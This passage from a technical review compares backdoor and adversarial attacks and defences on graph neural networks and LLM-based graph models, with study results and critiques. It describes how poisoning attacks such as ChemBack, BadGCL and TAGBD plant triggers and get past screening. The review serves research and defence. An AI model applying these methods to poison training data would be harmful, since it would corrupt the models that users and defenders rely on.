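where $a$ is the share of poisoned records that ChemGuard admits and $c$ is the share of clean ones.

On BBBP, a set of 2,039 molecules labelled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain, ChemGuard admitted 8.1% of GTA's poisoned molecules. If it admits all the clean ones, an attempt to poison 10% of the data poisons only 0.9%.

With a GCN, ChemGuard lowered GTA's attack success rate (ASR) on BBBP from 73.2% to 54.5%, and UGBA's ASR on Tox21, a toxicity dataset, from 97.1% to 22.8%. It helped much less with other architectures. On BACE, a set of possible enzyme inhibitors, UGBA's ASR after screening was 15.4% for the GCN but between 93% and 96% for four other GNNs.

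These high ASRs are hard to reconcile with the admission rates. A rejected molecule counts as a failed attack, so the ASR can't exceed the share of test molecules that pass the screen with the trigger attached. At least 93% of UGBA's test molecules must therefore have passed, although only 10.3% of its poisoned training molecules did. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain the difference, so it is uncertain how much protection ChemGuard gives.

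### ChemBack: a backdoor that passes the screen

ChemBack, the attack that Nguyen and colleagues propose, uses only triggers that are chemically valid:

1. Collect small fragments from the available molecules.
2. Try attaching each fragment to other molecules with a single bond, and discard any result that ChemGuard rejects.
3. Prefer the fragments that make the altered molecules most similar to real members of the target class.
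4. Attach the chosen fragment to some training molecules from outside the target class and label them as the target class.

For step 3, ChemBack describes each molecule by a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 zeros and ones that records which small groups of atoms the molecule contains. The Tanimoto similarity of two fingerprints is the number of ones they share, divided by the number of positions where either has a one. If two fingerprints have 30 ones each and share 20, their similarity is 20/40 = 0.5. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or to a surrogate.

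The table shows the ASR when the attacker poisons 10% of the training data. The SIDER figures are averages over its 27 categories of drug side effects. Motif-Backdoor is an older attack that uses recurring molecular fragments as triggers. Spectral Signatures, a defence from research on images, removes training examples whose internal representations are outliers.

| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Spectral Signatures | DShield | RGCN | RIGBD | PGNNCert |
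|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | GTA | 73.2% | 48.9% | 42.2% | 45.9% | 37.4% | 36.9% |
| BBBP | Motif-Backdoor | 72.2% | 50.3% | 43.7% | 46.8% | 35.6% | 46.7% |
| BBBP | UGBA | 60.7% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 57.5% | 34.9% | 35.2% |
| BBBP | DPGBA | 69.2% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 66.8% | 48.9% | 49.3% |
| BBBP | ChemBack | 69.4% | 68.7% | 66.6% | 67.1% | 61.4% | 68.3% |
| SIDER | GTA | 66.5% | 45.4% | 40.8% | 42.2% | 36.7% | 38.2% |
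| SIDER | Motif-Backdoor | 83.3% | 63.2% | 58.4% | 55.8% | 40.7% | 41.2% |
| SIDER | UGBA | 86.2% | 85.0% | 82.4% | 82.7% | 41.3% | 80.4% |
| SIDER | DPGBA | 49.7% | 48.7% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 44.3% | 48.9% |
| SIDER | ChemBack | 99.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% | 96.9% | 92.7% | 93.5% |

RIGBD did best in nine of the ten rows, but it lowered ChemBack's ASR by only eight points on BBBP and six on SIDER. GNNGuard and Pro-GNN did little better than DShield against ChemBack.

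The low ASRs in the table are hard to interpret because these are yes-or-no tasks. An unattacked GCN gets only 63.3% of the labels right on SIDER, so it may assign many molecules to the target class without any backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how often this happens. An ASR of 40% on SIDER could therefore mean either that a defence failed or that it removed the backdoor completely. ChemBack's 92.7% is high enough to leave little doubt that the backdoor worked.

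DShield probably does so badly against ChemBack because ChemBack ranks molecules by similarity. DShield looks for examples that a model trained without labels places far from their labelled class, and ChemBack picks molecules that already resemble that class. But UGBA also had an ASR of 82.4% against DShield on SIDER, whereas Yu and colleagues measured 1.3% on Cora, so the change of task probably matters too.

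RIGBD has a more basic problem with molecules, because it relies on a trigger losing its influence when its connecting edge is removed. But the GCN in these tests labels a molecule from the average of all its atoms' representations. If a five-atom fragment is attached to a 20-atom molecule, the fragment still makes up a fifth of the atoms in that average after the bond is cut.

PGNNCert's results don't contradict its certificate, which does not cover false labels.

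ChemBack lowered the GCN's accuracy on clean BBBP molecules from 86.3% to 81.1%, so a defender who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop and investigate.

### The case for defending in stages

Nguyen and colleagues argue that screening and later defences complement each other. ChemGuard limits which poisoned records reach the model, and defences such as RIGBD then weaken what the model learns from those that get through. ChemGuard also left the accuracy of the unattacked GCN unchanged on all four datasets.

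However, they ran the defences in the table without ChemGuard, so the table doesn't show that a combination works better than its parts. Against UGBA on SIDER, the ASR was 53.1% with ChemGuard alone and 41.3% with RIGBD alone. Nobody has reported the ASR with both. Adding ChemGuard would change nothing against ChemBack, because all of ChemBack's poisoned records pass ChemGuard's checks.

In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues did apply two checks in sequence, running Spectral Signatures on the molecules that ChemGuard had admitted. When they removed the similarity ranking from ChemBack, the second check lowered the ASR from 68.9% to 31.5% on BBBP and from 98.7% to 39.3% on SIDER. A second check therefore gives the attacker another requirement to meet, but with the ranking restored, ChemBack could meet both with almost no loss of effectiveness.

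This limits how much we can expect extra checks to help. If two checks each miss 30% of poisoned examples, only 9% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 30% do when they miss the same examples. An attacker who knows about both checks will look for examples that both miss.

Defences that cover several stages are rare. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, most of them outside graph learning. Nearly 60% of the defences act only after training and 33% during it, while fewer than 1% cover every stage. They also found that researchers almost never test a defence against attackers who know about it. In their experiments, which used images, the same defence could do well in one setup and badly in another.

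### BadGCL: a backdoor that survives later training

The second study, *BadGCL* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is about continual learning, in which a model trains on a series of tasks and should stay accurate on the earlier ones. It divides CoraFull, a larger relative of Cora with 70 classes, into 35 tasks of two classes each. In the easier version of the test, the model is given each node's task and chooses between that task's two classes. In the harder version, it chooses among all the classes it has been trained on so far.

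Ordinary backdoors fade as the model learns new tasks. When the attacker poisoned only the first task, UGBA's attack success rate had fallen to about 3% by the end of the harder test. BadGCL's attacker also acts only during the first task, but can change the training procedure as well as the data. The attacker designs the trigger so that strengthening the backdoor changes the model's weights in a similar way to improving accuracy on clean nodes. Later training that preserves what the model learned from the first task therefore also preserves the backdoor.

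Li, Zhao and colleagues tested five defences, two of which work differently from those in the molecule study. AACL, a defence for continual learning, trains the model on correctly labelled examples that carry a decoy trigger.

A²GBD, the "attack-agnostic" defence by Du and colleagues, first ranks nodes by suspicion. The ranking depends on how uncertain the model is about a node, how unusual its links are, and how much its representation shifts when the neighbourhood changes slightly. An agent trained by reinforcement learning then repairs the top-ranked nodes in several steps. At each step it can remove edges between dissimilar nodes, make the model's predictions less confident, or blend a node's features with those of its neighbours:

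$$x_i \leftarrow \alpha\,x_i + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} x_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the feature vector of node $i$, $N(i)$ is its set of neighbours, and $\alpha$ is the share of its own features that it keeps. The actions are meant to cover different triggers. Removing edges does nothing to a SPEAR trigger, because the trigger is in the node's own features, but blending weakens it. If a poisoned account has a 1 on the trigger feature and its neighbours have 0, two rounds with $\alpha$ = 0.5 reduce the 1 to 0.25. Blending also weakens any genuine feature that sets a node apart from its neighbours, such as the behaviour of a fraudster among honest customers.

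The table shows the results after all 35 tasks. Accuracy is the average over the tasks.

| Defence | ASR, easier test | Accuracy, easier test | ASR, harder test | Accuracy, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 92.5% | 98.7% | 77.9% |
| AGNNCert | 99.3% | 92.4% | 98.5% | 77.8% |
| AACL | 96.8% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 74.6% |
| Outlier detection | 96.5% | 91.9% | 95.6% | 76.6% |
| RIGBD | 94.9% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 75.2% |
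| A²GBD | 91.8% | 84.3% | 89.4% | 68.9% |

None of the defences stopped the backdoor. A²GBD lowered the ASR most, by 7.7 points in the easier test and 9.3 in the harder one, but accuracy fell by about the same amount (8.2 and 9.1 points). Du and colleagues had reported that A²GBD keeps clean accuracy high.

Li, Zhao and colleagues applied A²GBD only to the first task's data, but most of the accuracy loss must come from later tasks. The first task counts for 1/35 of the average, so even getting every label in it wrong would lower the average by less than three points. Accuracy on later tasks may have fallen because the repairs gave the model a poor start.

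A²GBD was not always the most effective defence either. BadGCL normally keeps the number of links inside its trigger close to a set level. In a harder test without this restriction, RIGBD lowered the ASR to 69.8% and reduced accuracy by 4.6 points, while A²GBD lowered the ASR only to 83.4% and reduced accuracy by 12.9 points.

### Were the defences tested fairly?

AGNNCert's ASR of 99% is surprising, because it means that the target class still won the vote nearly every time. Li, Zhao and colleagues used AGNNCert only for predictions after training, and say that voting can't erase a backdoor from a trained model. That is true, but voting should be able to block the attack without erasing the backdoor. With node-centric division, each trigger node can alter at most one vote on a given target, so the other votes should be the same as without the trigger. The target class could still win if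 there were very few subgraphs, but Li, Zhao and colleagues don't report how many they used.

The study applied outlier detection, RIGBD and A²GBD to the first task's graph. RIGBD is designed for a defender who controls training, whereas in BadGCL the attacker supplies a model that already contains the backdoor. Cleaning the graph helps only if the defender then retrains the model, and it is unclear whether the study included this retraining.

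Their reason for leaving out DShield is also weak. They say it needs information about the target label, and that a continual learner doesn't keep labels from earlier tasks. But DShield infers the target class itself, and the labels that both it and RIGBD need are still available during the first task, which is when they applied every defence except AGNNCert.

People who present an attack have little reason to spend time making each defence work as well as it can. Zhang and colleagues, who designed RIGBD, acknowledge that defences without guarantees may fail against adaptive attacks. But the two studies also tested most of the defences outside the setting they were built for, so we can't tell how much of the results is due to the strength of the attack and how much to the change of task.

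### One all-purpose model or a series of checks

The two studies are good evidence that somebody who labels molecules or runs a continual learner shouldn't rely on a defence just because it worked on Cora. They don't show whether a series of checks is better than one all-purpose model, because they left out RGMoE, the main candidate for such a model, and never compared a full series with a single defence.

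RGMoE would need changes to work in either setting. It chooses experts for each node, whereas a molecule gets one label for the whole graph. In continual learning, an attacker who controls the first task could interfere with both the experts and the router, so the defender would have to retrain them on trusted data.

A defender can also combine defences by screening the data before training a model with the method in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*. The main decision is which checks to add. In the harder BadGCL test, outlier detection lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, RIGBD by 2.7 and A²GBD by 9.1. If these losses added up, using all three would lower accuracy by about 13 points. There is no evidence yet that the combination would stop the attack.

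A check like ChemGuard is easier to justify because it rejects only records that could not be genuine. Other fields have fewer strict rules than chemistry. A platform can reject accounts with impossible feature values, but a limit on the number of links is partly a guess about normal behaviour, and an attacker can stay just below it.

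## Whether protection against one attack weakens protection against another

Combining several defences, or building one model to resist several attacks, works well only if the protections don't interfere with each other, and sometimes they do. For example, GNNGuard ignores neighbours that differ from a node, which helps if an attacker has added false neighbours. But if the attacker has altered the node itself, the same rule cuts the node off from its real neighbours.

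Experiments on graphs have measured this conflict for changed links and changed text. For backdoors, much of the evidence still comes from image models.

### Adversarial training and backdoors in image models

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly to make a trained model misclassify it, much like an evasion attack on a graph. The standard protection is adversarial training, which trains the model on such images. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) summarises several experimental papers on how this training affects vulnerability to backdoors, including Weng and colleagues (2020). The general finding is that models made robust to certain adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors.

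The small graph from the first section shows how this could happen. Suppose a fake account in the training data carries a trigger node and the false label "genuine". The backdoored classifier gives the account a score of 1 − 8 × 1/4 = −1, which matches the false label. Adversarial training adds edges that push the score away from that label. Four edges to other fake accounts reduce the trigger's share of the neighbourhood from a quarter to an eighth, and the score rises to 1 − 8 × 1/8 = 0.

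To keep predicting "genuine", the model has to weight the trigger more strongly, for instance at −12 instead of −8. The same trigger then produces a score of −2 instead of −1 at test time, so the backdoor is harder to dilute. Mujkanovic and colleagues suspected that adversarial training on a poisoned graph carries this risk.

This conflict is not inevitable in theory. Głuch and colleagues prove that every learning task allows at least one of three things:

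- a hidden backdoor that serves as a watermark and that others can't remove with limited computing power
- a defence against adversarial examples
- an attack whose inputs look ordinary and fool every defender with given resources

Some constructed tasks allow both a watermark and a defence. The theorem is about what is possible for a task, so it doesn't predict what a particular training method will do to a particular model.

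### PUD: removing a backdoor with adversarial examples

Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found that backdoor and adversarial attacks are linked in a way a defender can use. They made adversarial examples designed to make image models give any wrong label. A clean model's wrong labels were spread about evenly over the classes, but a backdoored model trained on CIFAR-10 put more than 40% of the examples in the backdoor's target class. The pattern was similar for other target classes, backdoors and datasets.

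The same thing can happen in the small graph. The backdoored classifier responds eight times as strongly to the second feature as to the first, so an attacker looking for the smallest effective change will find the trigger. An injected account with +1 on the first feature flips the fake account's label once its own second feature exceeds 0.5. Without using the second feature, it would need a value below −3 on the first. False edges between ordinary accounts can't imitate the trigger, because those accounts all have 0 on the second feature. If the link carries over to graphs, it should be more useful for node injection than for edge manipulation.

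Niu and colleagues also prove a version of the link for a linear classifier, assuming a certain margin and a limited attack budget. If $r$ is the adversarial change and $r_P$ is the part of it that points in the direction of the trigger $P$, then

$$\frac{|r_P|}{|r|} \ge \frac{aL}{\sqrt{a^2L^2+(L+c)^2}}, \qquad a=\sqrt{2}-1, \quad L=\ell\,|P|^2, \quad c=\frac{\sqrt{2}\,K}{e^{\tau}+K}$$

where $\ell$ is the number of poisoned images, $K$ the number of classes and $\tau$ the margin by which the model separates clean images. They conclude that the change is very similar to the trigger, but the bound is weaker than that. However large $L$ becomes, the right-hand side stays below 0.39. This is still far more than chance, since a random change to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, would typically give about 0.02.

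Their defence, Progressive Unified Defense (PUD), starts with a backdoored model and a small extra dataset that may itself contain some poisoned images. After an initial filtering of this dataset, it repeats five steps:

1. Make adversarial examples from the extra images and train the model to give them the labels of the original images.
2. Train on the unaltered images to recover clean accuracy.
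3. Average the successive versions of the model into a more stable "teacher" model.
4. Remove images on which the teacher and the original backdoored model disagree, and filter the rest for outliers.
5. Train the model to stop predicting the given labels of the removed images.

The labels explain why step 1 can remove a backdoor even though adversarial training on poisoned data may strengthen one. If an adversarial example resembles an image with a trigger but has its correct label, training on it weakens the association between the trigger and the target class. As the backdoor weakens, step 1 becomes ordinary adversarial training.

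On CIFAR-10, PUD lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of five backdoors from about 99–100% to at most 1.4%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points. The next table compares PUD with two forms of adversarial training. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under PGD, a standard gradient-based attack, both in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | TRADES | PUD |
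|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0 / 0.01 | 89.5 / 77.5 | 84.8 / 71.1 | 92.3 / 76.1 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99.4 / 11.8 | 92.2 / 70.8 | 94.3 / 74.0 | 98.5 / 68.5 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 98.7 / 3.6 | 94.3 / 79.2 | 91.3 / 77.8 | 94.5 / 79.9 |

The CIFAR-10 figure is uncertain. In a separate test of PUD's components, on a model with one backdoor, accuracy under attack was 59.4% instead of 76.1%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

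The component test shows that the two kinds of protection can improve together. Adding the averaging step to an earlier version of the method lowered the ASR from 1.15% to 0.84% and raised accuracy under attack from 50.6% to 56.7%. Adding step 5 lowered the ASR to 0.48% and left accuracy under attack unchanged. These results are compatible with the earlier finding about adversarial training, because PUD repairs a model after an attack, while that finding is about how vulnerable a robust model is to a new backdoor.

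### Changed links and changed text

In many graphs, each node has text attached, such as a paper's abstract or a user's profile. A GNN needs an encoder to turn this text into features, while a large language model (LLM) can process the text of a node and its neighbours directly. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares both approaches on ten datasets, including citation networks, Wikipedia pages, social networks and online shops.

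In the main test-time experiments, the link attack changed 20% of the edges. The text attack used an LLM to rewrite the text of 40% of the test nodes so that it no longer fitted their class. The table shows accuracy in percent on Cora and on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia pages. The first four models are GNNs that use features from the language model RoBERTa. LLaGA gives an LLM a numerical summary of the node's neighbourhood. SFT-neighbor is an LLM with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned to label a node from its own text and the text of up to six neighbours.

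| Model | Cora, no attack | Cora, links | Cora, text | WikiCS, no attack | WikiCS, links | WikiCS, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8 | 73.3 | 81.1 | 84.9 | 31.5 | 73.3 |
| GNNGuard | 83.6 | 83.6 | 51.9 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 47.1 |
| SoftMedian | 85.4 | 80.0 | 66.0 | 83.5 | 81.4 | 51.5 |
| RUNG | 84.9 | 84.6 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 82.7 | 48.1 |
| LLaGA | 86.3 | 75.2 | 81.7 | 84.9 | 67.0 | 61.1 |
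| SFT-neighbor | 88.3 | 82.4 | 75.7 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 51.5 |
| SFT-auto | 83.3 | 82.6 | 76.8 | 86.4 | 84.1 | 77.8 |

Apart from SFT-auto, the models that best resist changed links tend to be harmed most by changed text. GNNGuard lost nothing to the link attack on Cora or WikiCS, but it lost 32 points on Cora and 36 on WikiCS to the text attack. The plain GCN lost only 7 points on Cora and 12 on WikiCS to the text attack, but it lost 53 points on WikiCS to the link attack.

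The small graph shows why. Suppose a fake account with two fake friends changes its own profile value from +1 to −1. A plain average gives (−1 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.33, so the account still counts as fake. GNNGuard compares the new profile with the friends' profiles, gets a cosine of −1 and drops both friends. That leaves only the false profile, so the account counts as genuine.

Lei and colleagues found the same result in a more controlled test. Adding a similarity filter like GNNGuard's to SFT-neighbor raised its accuracy on Cora from 82.4% to 84.2% under the link attack but lowered it from 75.7% to 53.4% under the text attack.

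How much accuracy a model loses to false links also depends on how much real links help it. On Pubmed, a fine-tuned LLM was 95.0% accurate without neighbours and 95.1% with them, and the link attack lowered SFT-neighbor's accuracy by only 0.4 points. On Computer, a network of products, neighbours raised accuracy from 77.2% to 89.7%, and the attack lowered SFT-neighbor's accuracy by 7.4 points.

The link attack in these tests wasn't adaptive. Lei and colleagues designed it against a GCN with word-count features, so the results probably overstate GNNGuard's robustness. They also tried attacks limited to edges between similar nodes, and these damaged GNNGuard most when the attacker's similarity threshold was close to GNNGuard's own. GNNGuard's accuracy also depends heavily on the text encoder. On Cora under the main link attack, it was 67.2% with word counts and 83.6% with RoBERTa, which separates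 nodes of different classes more clearly.

### SFT-auto: deciding whether to trust the text or the links

An obvious remedy is to train on both kinds of disturbance at once. Lei and colleagues tried this with SFT-neighbor, using false neighbours, replaced text or both. The results on WikiCS were:

| Training | Accuracy under link attack | Accuracy under text attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT-neighbor | 86.0% | 51.5% |
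| With false neighbours | 84.4% | 50.6% |
| With replaced text | 80.0% | 68.3% |
| With both | 82.1% | 66.2% |
| SFT-auto | 84.1% | 77.8% |

Training on both disturbances gave most of the benefit against changed text but lowered accuracy under the link attack by about four points. One possible reason is that the model learned a compromise and applied it to every node. SFT-auto instead tries to work out what has happened to each node. It trains one LLM on three kinds of example: ordinary nodes, nodes with text from another class and the label "text attacked", and nodes with no text, which the model must classify from their neighbours. At test time it works as follows:

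1. Ask the LLM for the node's class, with "text attacked" as an additional option.
2. If the answer is "text attacked", ask again using only the neighbours.
3. Otherwise, check whether at least half of the neighbours have a cosine similarity to the node below 0.5. If so, keep the node's text and drop the dissimilar neighbours.
4. Classify all other nodes from their own text and their neighbours, leaving out neighbours whose text seems to have been attacked.

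A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can judge each model by the lower of its two accuracies under attack. On WikiCS, the lower accuracy is 77.8% for SFT-auto and at most 61.1% for the other models in the first table. On Cora, SFT-auto is only about one point ahead of SFT-neighbor. On Pubmed, the plain GCN does better, with 80.1% compared with SFT-auto's 77.9%.

SFT-auto also has lower clean accuracy than SFT-neighbor, by 5.0 points on Cora and 6.2 on Computer. Some of the link-attack results may be mislabelled, because another table in the paper attributes SFT-auto's figures for four datasets to SFT-neighbor.

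SFT-auto's check for altered text might help an attacker who adds false neighbours. The prompt tells the LLM to answer "text attacked" if a node's class is unclear or differs from that of most neighbours. A node with many false neighbours fits that description too, so SFT-auto could discard its genuine text and rely on the false neighbours. The same could happen, without any attack, to a fraudster who deals mostly with honest customers. The tests with injected nodes leave out SFT-auto, and its published results cover link and text attacks separately but not together.

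The approach also seems to need an LLM. When Lei and colleagues replaced the LLM with a GCN, the defence was much worse under both attacks, and SFT-auto was 6 to 17 times better than the GCN version at detecting altered text. RGMoE and the other GNN defences therefore can't simply adopt it.

### Poisoned training text

The conflict between text and links was weaker when the attacker changed the training data. EvenNet, a GNN that ignores neighbours an odd number of steps away, was 89.0% accurate on clean Pubmed data. Its accuracy fell to 88.9% after an attack on the links and 87.6% after an attack that replaced the text of 80% of the training nodes. A GCN's accuracy fell from 87.4% to 78.4% and 86.4% respectively under the same attacks. The test nodes keep their real text in this setting, which probably helps.

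LLMs were more sensitive to false training text. On Citeseer, this text lowered SFT-neighbor's accuracy from 72.0% to 46.4%, while the GCN's fell from 74.0% to 68.7%. GNNGuard's accuracy fell to exactly 18.0% there with all three text encoders, so the model may have given every node the same label. Lei and colleagues report no results for SFT-auto under attacks on the training data.

They also did not test backdoors, which can use text too. In *Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose TAGBD, an attack that edits the text of a few training nodes, gives them the target label and leaves all links unchanged. It picks nodes that a surrogate model is unsure about. A small network then generates trigger text for each node from the surrogate's representation of that node, which also reflects its neighbours. The attacker either replaces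 the original text, which usually makes the attack stronger, or adds a short phrase to it, which makes the attack harder to notice.

TAGBD reached an ASR of up to 100% on Cora, 99.9% on Pubmed and almost 100% on OGB-Arxiv, and Luo and colleagues report that it remained highly effective under common defences. SFT-auto's training may not help against it, because that training teaches the LLM to recognise text from a different class, whereas TAGBD keeps the new text similar to the old. A poisoned node could also enter SFT-auto's training data as an ordinary example with its false label. RIGBD would probably miss TAGBD's trigger for the same reason it misses SPEAR's.

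### Edge defences and backdoors on graphs

Some backdoor experiments on GNNs included defences built against false edges, so they partly measure whether such defences make backdoors worse. In the tests by Feng, Ma and Dai, GNNGuard never raised a backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) by more than one point on Cora or OGB-Arxiv, and SoftMedian lowered it in all six tests on these datasets.

In the DShield experiments, however, removing edges between dissimilar nodes raised the attack success rate of GCBA on Cora by 18 points. GCBA puts its trigger in node features, so the filter may have removed links to neighbours that would have diluted the trigger, as GNNGuard does when a node's text changes. But GNNGuard lowered the success rate of SPEAR, which also puts its trigger in node features, on three of four datasets. The effect seems to depend on the attack and the data.

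The RGMoE results are some evidence that one model can improve robustness to edge manipulation, node injection and backdoors together, with some loss of clean accuracy. However, the tests did not include an adaptive attack.

All of these experiments are poorly suited to detecting the trade-off reported for images, because most of the backdoors already had an ASR above 90% without a defence, which left little room for an increase. If GNNGuard halved the number of poisoned nodes needed for an ASR of 90%, these results might not show it. A better test would compare that number with and without the edge defence.

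The image results are most worrying for adversarial training, but PerturbEmbedding, the version for GNNs by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, was not designed or tested for backdoors. The idea that adversarial training would strengthen a graph backdoor is therefore inferred from images and from examples like the small graph. There is also little evidence on whether removing a backdoor makes a GNN easier to mislead with false edges, because the experiments on backdoor defences such as DShield and CoGBD left out edge manipulation.
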